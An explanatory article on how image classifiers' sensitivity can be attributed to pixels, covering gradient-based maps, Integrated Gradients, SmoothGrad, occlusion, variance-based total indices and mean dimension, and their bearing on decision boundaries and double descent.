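# Pixel-level attribution of classifier sensitivity and what it shows about the decision boundary

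## What does it mean to assign a classifier's sensitivity to pixels?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn so many numbers from labelled examples that nobody can tell from those numbers how the network arrives at an answer. But a person can change the image and watch the output. Darkening some pixels slightly changes the output a lot, while others can change a good deal with almost no effect. A classifier's sensitivity is how much its output changes when its input changes, and a sensitivity map is an image in which each pixel's value is the share of that sensitivity assigned to it.

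People usually make such a map to find out whether a network responds to the object in a photograph or to the background. Researchers have also used the maps more ambitiously, to describe the decision boundary, the set of images at which the predicted class changes, and to detect overfitting, where a network fits its training images too closely to do well on new ones. Whether a map can serve these purposes depends on what it measures, which its name does not reliably indicate. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noted that the terms "sensitivity map", "saliency map" and "pixel attribution map" were used in different contexts, and chose "sensitivity map" for all of them.

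### Scores, classes and the decision boundary

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel, or three if the image is in colour. A greyscale image with 784 pixels, like the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, is therefore a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Two pixels are enough to explain the geometry, and their space can be drawn on paper.

Suppose each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the classifier has to choose between class A and class B. It computes a number for each class, called a score or logit:

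S_A(x) = 5x₁ + 4x₂

S_B(x) = 2x₁ + 8x₂ + 0.4

The classifier then predicts the class with the higher score. It is linear because each score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. For an image with a bright first pixel and a dark second one, x = (0.9, 0.2), the scores are 5.3 and 3.8, so it predicts A.

Only the score difference matters for that prediction. Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, make the same point about classifiers with many classes: a score on its own need not carry any information about the decision, whereas the differences do. In the example the difference is

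S_A(x) − S_B(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 0.4

which comes to 1.5 for this image. The decision boundary is where the difference is zero, here the straight line 3x₁ − 4x₂ = 0.4. The boundary normal is the direction perpendicular to that line. It is (3, −4), which is simply the list of weights in the score difference. Moving the image along the normal is the shortest way to change its class. In this case that means brightening the second pixel by four units for every three units by which one darkens the first.

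The margin is the distance from the image to the nearest point of the boundary. For a linear classifier, it equals the absolute score difference divided by the length of the weight vector. Here it is 1.5 / √(3² + 4²) = 0.3, and the nearest boundary point is (0.72, 0.44). With more than two classes, the margin is the smallest of the ratios computed between the predicted class and each other class.

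Many neural networks are piecewise linear, often because their units are ReLUs, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each score is then linear within each region of the input space, and the decision boundary is made of flat pieces. This causes a problem for sensitivity maps, which Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) describe in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. The derivatives of a score at an image need not be perpendicular to any real piece of the boundary. They may be perpendicular only to the extension of a piece beyond where it ends.

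The margins of trained networks are often so small that a change no person would notice, called an adversarial perturbation, can move an image across the boundary. Adversarial training defends against these perturbations by altering the training images within a small bound, in ways chosen to cause errors, and training the network to classify the altered images correctly. This moves the boundary away from the data but, as Etmann and colleagues note, reduces accuracy somewhat.

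### Three questions about a pixel

Someone who asks how important a pixel is could mean at least three things:

- **Sensitivity:** how far does the score move when the pixel changes a little?
- **Contribution:** how much of the score does the pixel account for?
- **Class change:** would changing the pixel alter the predicted class?

For the two-pixel classifier one can answer all of these exactly. At the image (0.9, 0.2) the answers are as follows.

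| | Pixel 1 (brightness 0.9) | Pixel 2 (brightness 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in A's score per unit of brightness | 5 | 4 |
| Change in the score difference per unit of brightness | 3 | −4 |
| Part of A's score, compared with a black pixel | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Change to this pixel alone that reaches the boundary | −0.5 | +0.375 |
| Predicted class if this pixel turns black | B | A |

Pixel 1 contributes more than five times as much to A's score as pixel 2 does. Yet the image reaches the decision boundary with a smaller change to pixel 2 than to pixel 1, provided pixel 2 is brightened. Turning pixel 2 black moves the image further into the region classified as A. Even the ranking of the pixels by sensitivity depends on whether one differentiates A's score or the score difference.

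*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two investments. An investor's capital in ten years is 1.05 times the amount put into the first plus 10 times the amount put into the second. An extra dollar therefore returns nearly ten times as much in the second investment. But an investor who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second gets $105,000 of the final $115,000 from the first. Ranking the investments by the return on an extra dollar gives the opposite order from ranking them by their contribution to the total, and both rankings are correct.

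*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that sensitivity and contribution also have different units. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output. The paper illustrates the two with the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point (0, 0). The derivative is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the function is sensitive only to x₁. The output of 1 comes entirely from the cosine term, so the paper credits it to x₂. But x₂ is itself 0, so one could equally say that neither input has contributed anything compared with an input of zeros. A contribution is always relative to something, and the methods below differ partly in what they compare with.

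### Maps for a single image

The simplest map is the input gradient, the list of derivatives of one class's score with respect to each pixel:

G_i(x) = ∂S_c(x) / ∂x_i

Here c is the class and i is the pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) derived the input gradient from the linear case, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A network's score is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and that function's weights are the derivatives. One backward pass computes them all. The input gradient drawn as an image is called a saliency map. Simonyan and colleagues drew the absolute value of the gradient, using the largest value across the colour channels for colour images, so their maps do not show whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the score.

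The input gradient measures only sensitivity to very small changes in the image. In a 2013 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Simonyan and colleagues used maps of this gradient to draw boxes around objects, although their network had not been trained on object locations. With five guesses per image, their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on marked locations. This is decent evidence that sensitive pixels tend to lie on the object, but it doesn't show where the predicted class would change.

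Most classifiers convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides exp(S_c) by the sum of the exponentials of all the class scores. A class's probability can therefore rise just because the other scores fall. Simonyan and colleagues saw this as a drawback when they generated images to represent a class, so they used scores instead. For studying the boundary, it is closer to an advantage. With two classes, the probability depends only on the score difference, so its gradient points along the gradient of that difference, which in the linear example is the boundary normal (3, −4). The gradient of A's score alone, (5, 4), points in a quite different direction.

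The input gradient is a bad measure of contribution where a score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the one-input function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. The derivative at x = 2 is zero. This is the correct sensitivity, but it would be odd to conclude that the input had nothing to do with the output's rise from 0 to 1.

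Gradient times input was an early attempt to measure contributions:

x_i × ∂S_c(x) / ∂x_i

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the gradient multiplied by the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For a linear score the estimate is exact, and it reproduces the 4.5 and 0.8 in the table. For the function that levels off, the estimate is still zero because it uses the same derivative at the same point. It is also zero for every pixel whose value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. They add that these maps look sharper than plain gradients, but that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself.

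Integrated Gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with the levelling-off. The user picks a baseline image b that stands for the absence of any content, usually a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image, averages the derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i dα

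In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by 2 gives a contribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the contributions of all pixels add up to S_c(x) − S_c(b), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of it.

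Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function min(x₁, x₂), which rises from 0 to 1 as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole increase to x₁. An older method from economics, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, assigns ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results somewhat subjective. Paths other than the straight line also satisfy completeness, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) is an attempt to choose a better one. The baseline is also a choice, and it affects the result. For example, a black pixel compared with a black baseline gets zero attribution.

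There is a more serious problem with inferring class changes from contributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods that are complete and linear, where linear roughly means that when inputs do not interact, each gets the contribution it would have on its own. These methods include Integrated Gradients and the popular SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features. The paper proves that, for moderately flexible models, users of these methods cannot conclude that they are doing better than random guessing about how the model would behave on a changed input, unless they make strong extra assumptions about the learning algorithm or the data. This applies to predicting whether the class would change if a given pixel changed.

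SmoothGrad returns to sensitivity, and tries to make the measurement less erratic. Smilkov and colleagues had noticed that a derivative can swing sharply between images that look identical to a person. They suggested adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the gradients:

SG_i(x) = (1/n) × Σ G_i(x + ε_k), summed over k = 1, …, n

Each ε_k is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. *SmoothGrad* found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the brightness range gave good maps, and that using more than 50 draws brought little improvement. The maps were judged by eye, since there was no correct map to compare them with. A SmoothGrad map shows the average sensitivity in a neighbourhood of the image rather than the sensitivity at the image itself, so a cleaner map is not necessarily a more accurate version of the input gradient. The noise also gives some of the copies impossible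 pixel values, such as brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these copies, and puts the proportion at up to 12.62% in a simple experiment.

Occlusion needs no derivatives at all. One covers part of the image and measures how much the score drops. In the single-pixel version that Ancona and colleagues use, the formula is

O_i(x) = S_c(x) − S_c(x with x_i set to 0)

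Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and drew two maps. One showed the probability of the correct class for each position of the square, and the other showed the most probable class. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the most probable class was "Pomeranian" for most positions, but it became "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. The second kind of map shows class changes directly, which none of the gradient methods does, but only for one particular alteration. Brightening the same region or covering a larger one might give a different result, and Ancona and colleagues found that the size of the patch strongly affected the map. The method is also slow, because every position requires a new run of the network.

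How much do the methods disagree in practice? For a linear score with no constant and a black baseline, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and single-pixel occlusion are identical. Ancona and colleagues compared the last two on an MNIST zero, using a network that was not linear. They deleted pixels in the order each map ranked them. At first the occlusion ranking lowered the score faster. After about 20 pixels, the Integrated Gradients ranking did. Their explanation is that each of several white pixels may matter little alone while the group matters a lot, and deleting one pixel at a time does not reveal that. They also proved that for these methods the contributions of every group of pixels match the effect of deleting that group only if the model behaves linearly. One number per pixel is not enough to describe pixels that act together. (Methods based on the boundary itself, which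 come later, start from a different place but still produce one number per pixel.)

### Maps over many images

Each of these maps describes a single image. Finding which pixels a classifier uses in general requires combining derivatives from many images, and the result depends heavily on how they are combined. *NeuralSens* (2020), a software package for analysing sensitivity, offers the derivative's mean, standard deviation and mean square over a dataset. Suppose a pixel's derivative is +2 for half of the images and −2 for the rest. The mean is 0, as if the pixel had no effect, but the mean square is 4.

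Smilkov and colleagues observe that a classifier recognising balls would have a positive gradient for a white ball on a dark background and a negative one for a dark ball on a bright background. Averaging the signed gradients over both kinds of photograph could cancel them, so that the ball no longer shows up. Squaring the gradients first avoids the cancellation but loses their direction, which is needed to find a boundary normal. Total indices, the variance-based measure explained in the next section, also use squares. They measure the average squared change in the output when a pixel is redrawn at random.

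Contributions can also be computed for a whole dataset. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) does this by building on Integrated Gradients, and it allows random baselines. With random baselines, the contributions for an image add up to the difference between the classifier's output for that image and its average output over the baselines. Averaging across images makes most sense when a given pixel represents roughly the same thing in each image, which is more or less true of centred digits but much less true of holiday photographs.

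The input gradient and Integrated Gradients both describe a single image, although Ancona and colleagues call the first "local" and the second "global". By "global" they mean that the method compares the image with a baseline.

### Overfitting, label noise and double descent

A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training examples, and so makes more errors on new examples than its training results suggest. According to the textbook account, larger models overfit more. As a model grows, its error on new examples (the test error) first falls because the model can capture more of the real structure, then rises because it starts to capture accidental patterns.

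In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed that test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit all its training data. Beyond the threshold, the error falls again, often below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent. In one experiment, they trained a simple model with a random, fixed first layer on 10,000 MNIST digits. The error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model was useless as a classifier. They also trained ordinary two-layer networks on 4,000 digits. With ten classes, these networks have to match 40,000 numbers, and the threshold appeared at about 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units.

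Their explanation is that a model at the threshold has barely enough freedom to fit the data, so it ends up with whatever function fits, however contorted. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one. They illustrate this with curves through ten points. The curve with 40 random features has weights of total size 695 (on a suitable scale), and the one with 4,000 has 159.

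*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in a variety of modern deep networks, over training time as well as model size. Longer training can first raise the test error and then lower it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that this does not mean bigger is always better.

Many of these experiments use label noise, where some of the training labels are replaced at random, usually on purpose. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 15% of the labels made wrong. The noise makes overfitting easy to see, because a network can fit a wrong label only by learning something false. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a blog post about experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, says that without added noise the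 peak is much smaller and easy to miss.

The double descent peak is sometimes absent. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), networks that distinguished threes from fives in MNIST improved as they grew, and the peak appeared only when 20% label noise was added. But *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports double descent without deliberately corrupted labels on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with a hundred classes. So label noise isn't necessary, at least on harder tasks. Still, an effect found with noisy labels may be much weaker or absent with clean ones, and the same caution applies to pixel maps of overfitted networks.

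There is still no complete theory of this. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) compare the threshold to a phase transition, a critical point where the variance of the fitted model diverges, so that slightly different training data would produce a very different function. Most of the maps above are made from that function's derivatives, so the threshold is an obvious place to look for changes in the maps.

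## How can sensitivity over many images be divided among pixels?

Variance-based indices avoid the cancellation that can occur when averaging a pixel's derivative over many images. They treat the pixels as random numbers and split the resulting variance of the output among them. Engineers have long used such indices to find out which uncertain inputs of a simulation matter, usually among a dozen or so. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so the indices require a lot of computation. The pixels are also strongly correlated, which is a harder problem than the amount of computation.

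### Splitting up the variance

Let f(x) be a single output of the classifier, such as the score of one class or its probability. Now draw each pixel at random, independently of all the others. The output becomes a random number too, with some mean and some variance σ². The functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance"), which Hoeffding introduced in 1948, writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each set of pixels:

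f(x) = f₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + …

One builds up the terms from the smallest set. The first, f₀, is the mean output. The term for pixel i is the average output when that pixel has the value x_i, minus the mean:

f_i(x_i) = E[f(x) | x_i] − f₀

The term for a pair is whatever the two pixels do together that their separate terms leave out:

f_ij(x_i, x_j) = E[f(x) | x_i, x_j] − f_i(x_i) − f_j(x_j) − f₀

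Larger sets work the same way. Every term except f₀ has an average of zero over each of its own pixels. This makes any two terms uncorrelated, because at least one of them contains a pixel that the other lacks, and averaging their product over that pixel gives zero. So the variances simply add up:

σ² = Σ σ_u², summed over all non-empty sets u

Here σ_u² is the variance of the term for the set u. The 784 pixels of an MNIST digit form 2^784 − 1 non-empty sets, which is more than 10^236 and far too many to compute their variances one at a time.

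The total index of a pixel adds up the variances of all the terms that involve it:

τ_i² = Σ σ_u², summed over the sets u that contain i

This still looks hopeless, since half of all sets contain any given pixel. But there is a second formula for the same quantity. Take a random image x, and let x′ be the same image with pixel i redrawn. Then

τ_i² = ½ E[(f(x) − f(x′))²]

The terms without pixel i are the same for both images, so they cancel in the difference. Call the sum of the remaining terms g. If the other pixels stay fixed, g(x) and g(x′) are independent draws of a quantity with mean zero, and the mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. Halving it gives the variance of g, which is the sum in the first formula.

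The mean dimension measures how many pixels interact on average. It weights the size of each set, |u|, by that set's share of the variance:

mean dimension = Σ |u| σ_u² / σ² = Σ τ_i² / σ²

The two sums are equal because a set of three pixels, for example, appears in three total indices. The first sum runs over 2^784 − 1 sets and the second over 784 pixels. The mean dimension is 1 if the output is a sum of functions of single pixels, and it cannot exceed the number of pixels.

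Total indices usually add up to more than σ², because each interaction is counted in full for every pixel in it. Dividing each term equally among its pixels instead gives shares that add up to σ². As *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) explains, these shares are Shapley values, an older method from economics that averages each input's contribution over the orders in which the inputs can be switched on. Equal division removes the excess over σ², which is useful because it shows how much the pixels interact.

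### Estimating a total index

Jansen's estimator, which dates from 1999, replaces the expectation in the second formula with an average:

1. Draw a random image and compute the classifier's output.
2. Redraw pixel i, keep the other pixels, and compute the output again.
3. Square the difference between the two outputs.
4. Repeat this N times, average the squares, and divide by 2. The result estimates τ_i².
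5. Do the same for every pixel. To get the mean dimension, add up the results and divide by the variance of the outputs.

With d pixels and a fresh pair of images each time, this takes 2Nd runs of the classifier. For 784 pixels and N = 100,000, that is about 157 million. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) compares this plan with two that reuse runs. The radial plan changes each pixel in turn from the same starting image and needs N(d + 1) runs. The "winding stairs" plan keeps each change and moves on to the next pixel, so each image is used in two comparisons and the total is Nd + 1 runs. Both plans roughly halve the number of runs.

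Plans that need fewer evaluations aren't always better. In the radial plan, a starting image with an extreme output can distort all d differences at once. Hoyt and Owen show that for a product of d standard normal variables, the radial plan is only about 3/d times as efficient as using fresh pairs. On the digit classifier they studied, winding stairs did better than the radial plan in every comparison. Shared errors are helpful for ranking pixels, however, because they partly cancel in the difference between two pixels' indices.

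### Pixels that are +1 or −1

The calculation becomes much simpler if every pixel is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Any function of such inputs is a sum of products of inputs, each with its own coefficient:

f(s) = Σ c_u × (product of s_i for all i in u)

This is the function's Fourier expansion. Each product has variance 1, so the variance belonging to a set is its squared coefficient, c_u².

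The total index now has a simple meaning as well. Define the discrete derivative as half the change in the output when input i goes from −1 to +1:

D_i f(s) = ½ [f(s with s_i = +1) − f(s with s_i = −1)]

Redrawing the input leaves it unchanged half of the time and flips it the other half. A flip changes the output by ±2 D_i f, so the mean squared change is ½ × 4 × E[(D_i f)²]. The total index is half of that, E[(D_i f)²], which is the mean squared discrete derivative.

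Take the function f = 2s₁ + s₂s₃:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrete derivative | 2 | s₃ | s₂ |
| Average of the derivative | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance due to this input alone | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total index | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The variance is 2² + 1² = 5. The total indices add up to 6 because the interaction between s₂ and s₃ counts once for each of them, so the mean dimension is 6/5 = 1.2. The inputs s₂ and s₃ would seem to have no effect if we averaged the derivative without squaring it, or if we used the first-order index (the third row), which is the variance due to an input alone.

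In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024) define the Boolean mean dimension (BMD) as a network's mean dimension on inputs made of independent, random +1s and −1s, whatever data the network was trained on. Computing the BMD requires no dataset, and the theory applies exactly because the inputs are independent. But these inputs look like television static, and it's an empirical question whether we can learn anything from them about the network's behaviour on photographs. Demyanenko and colleagues propose the BMD as an easily computed proxy for the ordinary mean dimension, which they consider infeasible to estimate because nobody knows the true distribution of the training images. They found that the BMD peaks near the interpolation threshold.

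One also can't simply apply the same expansion to real binary data. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, point out that it matches the functional ANOVA when each input is an independent fair coin flip, but real binary data are rarely like that.

### A digit classifier

Hoyt and Owen computed total indices for a small convolutional network (a network that applies the same small filters across the whole image). They trained it on 60,000 MNIST digits, and it classified 98.5% of 10,000 other digits correctly. The indices require a choice of distribution for each pixel, and they tried 13. In one, every pixel was black or white at random, and in another it was a random shade of grey. A third took each pixel's value from the same position in a randomly chosen training image, separately for every pixel. The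 other ten did the same, but each used only images of a single digit. Hoyt and Owen consider these ten the most relevant.

The table gives the range of mean dimensions over the network's ten outputs.

| Source of the pixel values | Scores (before softmax) | Probabilities (after softmax) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black or white | 1.66–1.79 | 8.67–18.69, but 936 for digit 1 |
| Random grey | 1.61–1.71 | 5.61–9.90, but 4,109 for digit 1 |
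| Same pixel, all images | 1.70–1.90 | 3.43–8.77 |
| Same pixel, images of one digit | 1.35–1.92 | 2.83–36.12 |

The scores have low mean dimensions, between 1.35 and 1.92, for a function of 784 pixels. This limits how much large interactions can matter. If the mean dimension is 1.92, sets of 100 or more pixels account for at most 0.92/99 of the variance, or just under 1%. If it is 1.35, single pixels acting alone account for at least 65%. The scores also changed little from one distribution to another, which is reassuring because none of the distributions is realistic.

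The probabilities have much higher mean dimensions than the scores, and these mean dimensions depend heavily on the distribution. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns sums into products, and products can involve many inputs at once. So the choice between scores and probabilities affects both the direction of a gradient and how much the pixels seem to interact.

Two of the estimates in the table, 936 and 4,109 for digit 1, are impossible because the mean dimension cannot exceed the number of pixels, which is 784. The cause is the division by σ². On random noise, the network's probability for digit 1 had a tiny variance, so a small absolute error in σ² can change the ratio enormously. Anyone who computes a mean dimension should therefore also check the output's variance, especially for probabilities, because a less extreme estimate could be wrong without exceeding 784. One such estimate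 is the 36.12 for digit 0 when the pixels came from images of 1s.

Hoyt and Owen also drew the indices as images, using pixel values from zeros. For the probability of a 0, the map of total indices has a bright spot just left of the centre that is missing from the map of first-order indices, so the pixels there matter mostly in combination with others. The same area is bright for the probabilities of 2 and 8, so the network apparently uses it to tell these digits from 0. The spot is fainter in the map of the scores, which means softmax created much, but not all, of the interaction.

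Hoyt and Owen note that such maps rely on the careful alignment of the MNIST digits, and suggest that other datasets may need a different approach.

### When pixels are correlated

The theory so far assumes independent pixels, but neighbouring pixels in a real image are usually similar. Drawing each pixel separately from images of 7s produces speckled, roughly 7-shaped images. A total index computed this way correctly describes how the network responds to those speckled images, but not necessarily how it responds to real 7s.

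One could instead keep a real image and redraw one pixel from the values that are plausible given all the others. This is hard to do and can give misleading results. Suppose two pixels are always equal, +1 in half of the images and −1 in the rest, and the output is the value of the first pixel. Redrawing the first pixel given the second always returns the same value, so the output never changes. Both pixels get an index of zero, although the first determines the output.

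Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, suggest swapping the value of one pixel in a real image for the value of the same pixel in another randomly chosen image. They call half the mean squared change in the output τ′_i. In the example, swapping gives the first pixel an index of 1 and the second an index of 0, as one would want. In general, τ′_i is zero only if the output does not depend on the pixel. However, an image with one swapped pixel may be unlike anything in the dataset, and Demyanenko and colleagues object that swapping neglects the correlations within an image.

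When pixels are correlated, the sum of the τ′_i divided by the variance is no longer a mean dimension, which is never below 1. For example, if the output is the sum of the two equal pixels, it is +2 or −2 and has variance 4. Each pixel has a swapping index of 1, so the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5.

Hahn and colleagues add an inverse PCA layer in front of the trained network before computing the mean dimension. Principal component analysis (PCA) writes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, chosen so that the weights are uncorrelated across the dataset. The inverse PCA layer turns the weights back into pixels, so the extended network takes weights as input and gives the same output as before. Hahn and colleagues can then swap weights between images instead of pixels.

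This method leaves the network unchanged, but uncorrelated weights can still depend on each other nonlinearly. The indices also now belong to patterns that can cover the whole image, so the method gives a single number for comparing networks but no map of the pixels.

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, extend the decomposition to correlated inputs that take a limited number of values. They require each interaction term to be uncorrelated with any function of only some of its inputs, so that the term contains only the effect that no smaller set of those inputs accounts for. They decomposed the probability that a network trained on pure black-and-white MNIST digits gives to the digit 3. Single-pixel terms explained 54% of the variance over the 60,000 real images. With 10,000 terms, and interactions limited to nearby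 pixels, this rose to 86%, and the computation took 15 minutes.

They also found that the decomposition is not unique if many combinations of inputs never occur, which is certainly true of images. If two pixels are always equal, crediting either one gives the same outputs on all of the data, so the data alone cannot determine how to divide the sensitivity between them. Ferrere and colleagues argue that this ambiguity comes from the data, not from their method, and that any similar decomposition would have the same problem. Swapping can resolve it, but only by testing the network on images that do not occur. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still describes computing the decomposition for dependent inputs as a difficult and open problem.

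### Comparing networks, and watching them train

Hahn and colleagues first tested their estimator on a function of three independent inputs whose mean dimension is known to be 1.24. For a network trained to imitate the function, they estimated 1.241. They then applied the estimator to CIFAR-10, whose photographs have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels. They used the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class as the output, so that one number covers all ten classes.

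Hahn and colleagues made the heatmaps by swapping pixels, without the PCA layer. They compared LeNet-5, a small, older network, with DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101, which have more than a hundred layers. In all three maps, the centre of the image, where one would expect the objects to be, matters most, and the edges hardly matter. The three colour channels look alike. The unimportant border is clearly wider for LeNet-5, and Hahn and colleagues suggest that the larger networks may use more of the image. The maps are averages over photographs of very different things, so they cannot show much more than this.

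The mean dimensions, computed with the PCA layer, differ more. The table gives the values after 120 epochs, or passes through the training data.

| Network | Mean dimension | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.55% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.58% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.14 | 22.43% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.29 | 21.47% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.65 | 20.98% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 or 8.06 | 19.18% or 21.19% |
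| ResNet-152 | 7.80 | 22.20% |

Mean dimension rises with network size up to about 50 layers, then levels off. ResNet-101 has two entries because Hahn and colleagues report different values in different places. They also report a different value for LeNet-5 elsewhere, 2.69. So a difference of 0.2 or 0.3, like the one between ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, probably means very little.

The table also gives a reason not to treat the mean dimension as a simple measure of overfitting. LeNet-5 has by far the lowest mean dimension and by far the highest test error, although it fits its training data perfectly, as do DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101. At least between architectures, more interaction can go with better predictions.

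During training, the mean dimension rose and then levelled off. In LeNet-5 most of the rise came in the early epochs, while in the two deeper networks it came later. Hahn and colleagues wonder whether a plateau could show that a network is complex enough for its task, but leave the question to future work.

They also treated each unit as an output to see where in a network the interactions arise. Linear layers on their own create hardly any interactions, which come mainly from activation functions such as ReLU and, in LeNet-5, also from max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. In LeNet-5 with ReLUs, the average estimated mean dimension over a layer fell as low as 0.79. Since a true mean dimension cannot be below 1, this suggests that the PCA weights were still far from independent.

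In a control experiment by Hoyt and Owen, an untrained ReLU network with random weights and 200 independent inputs had a mean dimension of 1.86. This is in the same range as the low scores they found on MNIST, although the network and the inputs were different. A low mean dimension may therefore result partly from how networks are built, and not only from training.

### Averaged squared gradients

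Computing total indices is slow because the pixels have to change one at a time. Gradients are much cheaper. Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, studied measures of this kind, such as the mean squared derivative:

ν_i = E[(∂f/∂x_i)²]

This is the average of the squared input gradient over random images. For inputs of +1 and −1, the mean squared discrete derivative was equal to the total index. For continuous inputs there is only an inequality. If the pixels are independent and pixel i is uniform between 0 and 1, then

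τ_i² ≤ ν_i / π²

If the pixel's value is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the bound is s²ν_i. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012) extended such bounds to many other distributions in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*.

A small average squared gradient ν therefore guarantees a small total index, but the total index can also be small when ν is large. For example, take f(x) = 0.01 sin(200πx), with x uniform between 0 and 1. The function stays within 0.01 of zero, and its total index is only 0.00005. But it oscillates so rapidly that ν = 2π², which makes the bound 2. This gap between the bound and the index matters for image classifiers, whose erratic derivatives motivated SmoothGrad.

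Lamboni and colleagues compared the two measures on a test function with 20 inputs, expressing both as shares of the variance. One input had a total index of 0.165 but a bound of 7.98, which is useless because no input can account for more than all of the variance. The bounds could also rank inputs in the wrong order. One input had an index of 0.069 and a bound of 0.675, while another had a higher index of 0.157 but a lower bound of 0.187. The bounds worked well for unimportant inputs, staying close to zero when the indices were close to zero.

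How tight the bound is depends on the function and the distribution. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) gives an example with normal inputs in which the bound equals the total index. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) adds a lower bound for inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1. If the size of the derivative is always between c and C, then τ_i² is between c²/12 and C²/12. In a ReLU network the derivative may well be zero somewhere, which makes the lower bound zero. The usual inequality fails for some heavy-tailed distributions, and *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) develops weighted versions for these cases.

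Averaged squared gradients are therefore good for finding pixels that can safely be ignored, but poor for ranking the rest. They also fail completely when the output jumps, as it does if it is 1 when the classifier predicts class A and 0 otherwise. The derivative of this output is zero everywhere except on the decision boundary, where it does not exist, so the average squared gradient is zero for every pixel. The total index still works, because it is half the probability that redrawing the pixel moves the image into or out of class A.

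### Indices for a single image

The same mathematics can explain the output for a single image. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, keep the image fixed and cover it with random masks. (Variance-based indices divided by σ² are usually called Sobol indices.) A mask is a grid of 11 × 11 cells, each with a random number between 0 and 1 that controls how far the pixels underneath fade towards a baseline such as black. The inputs are now the 121 numbers in the mask, which the researchers generate independently, so this avoids the problem of correlated pixels.

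The number of runs is N(d + 2), where d is the number of cells. Fel and colleagues found N = 32 sufficient, partly because they spread the masks evenly over the possibilities instead of drawing them purely at random. That makes 3,936 runs per image. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, indices for every pixel and channel would take almost five million runs at the same N, so they use a coarse grid.

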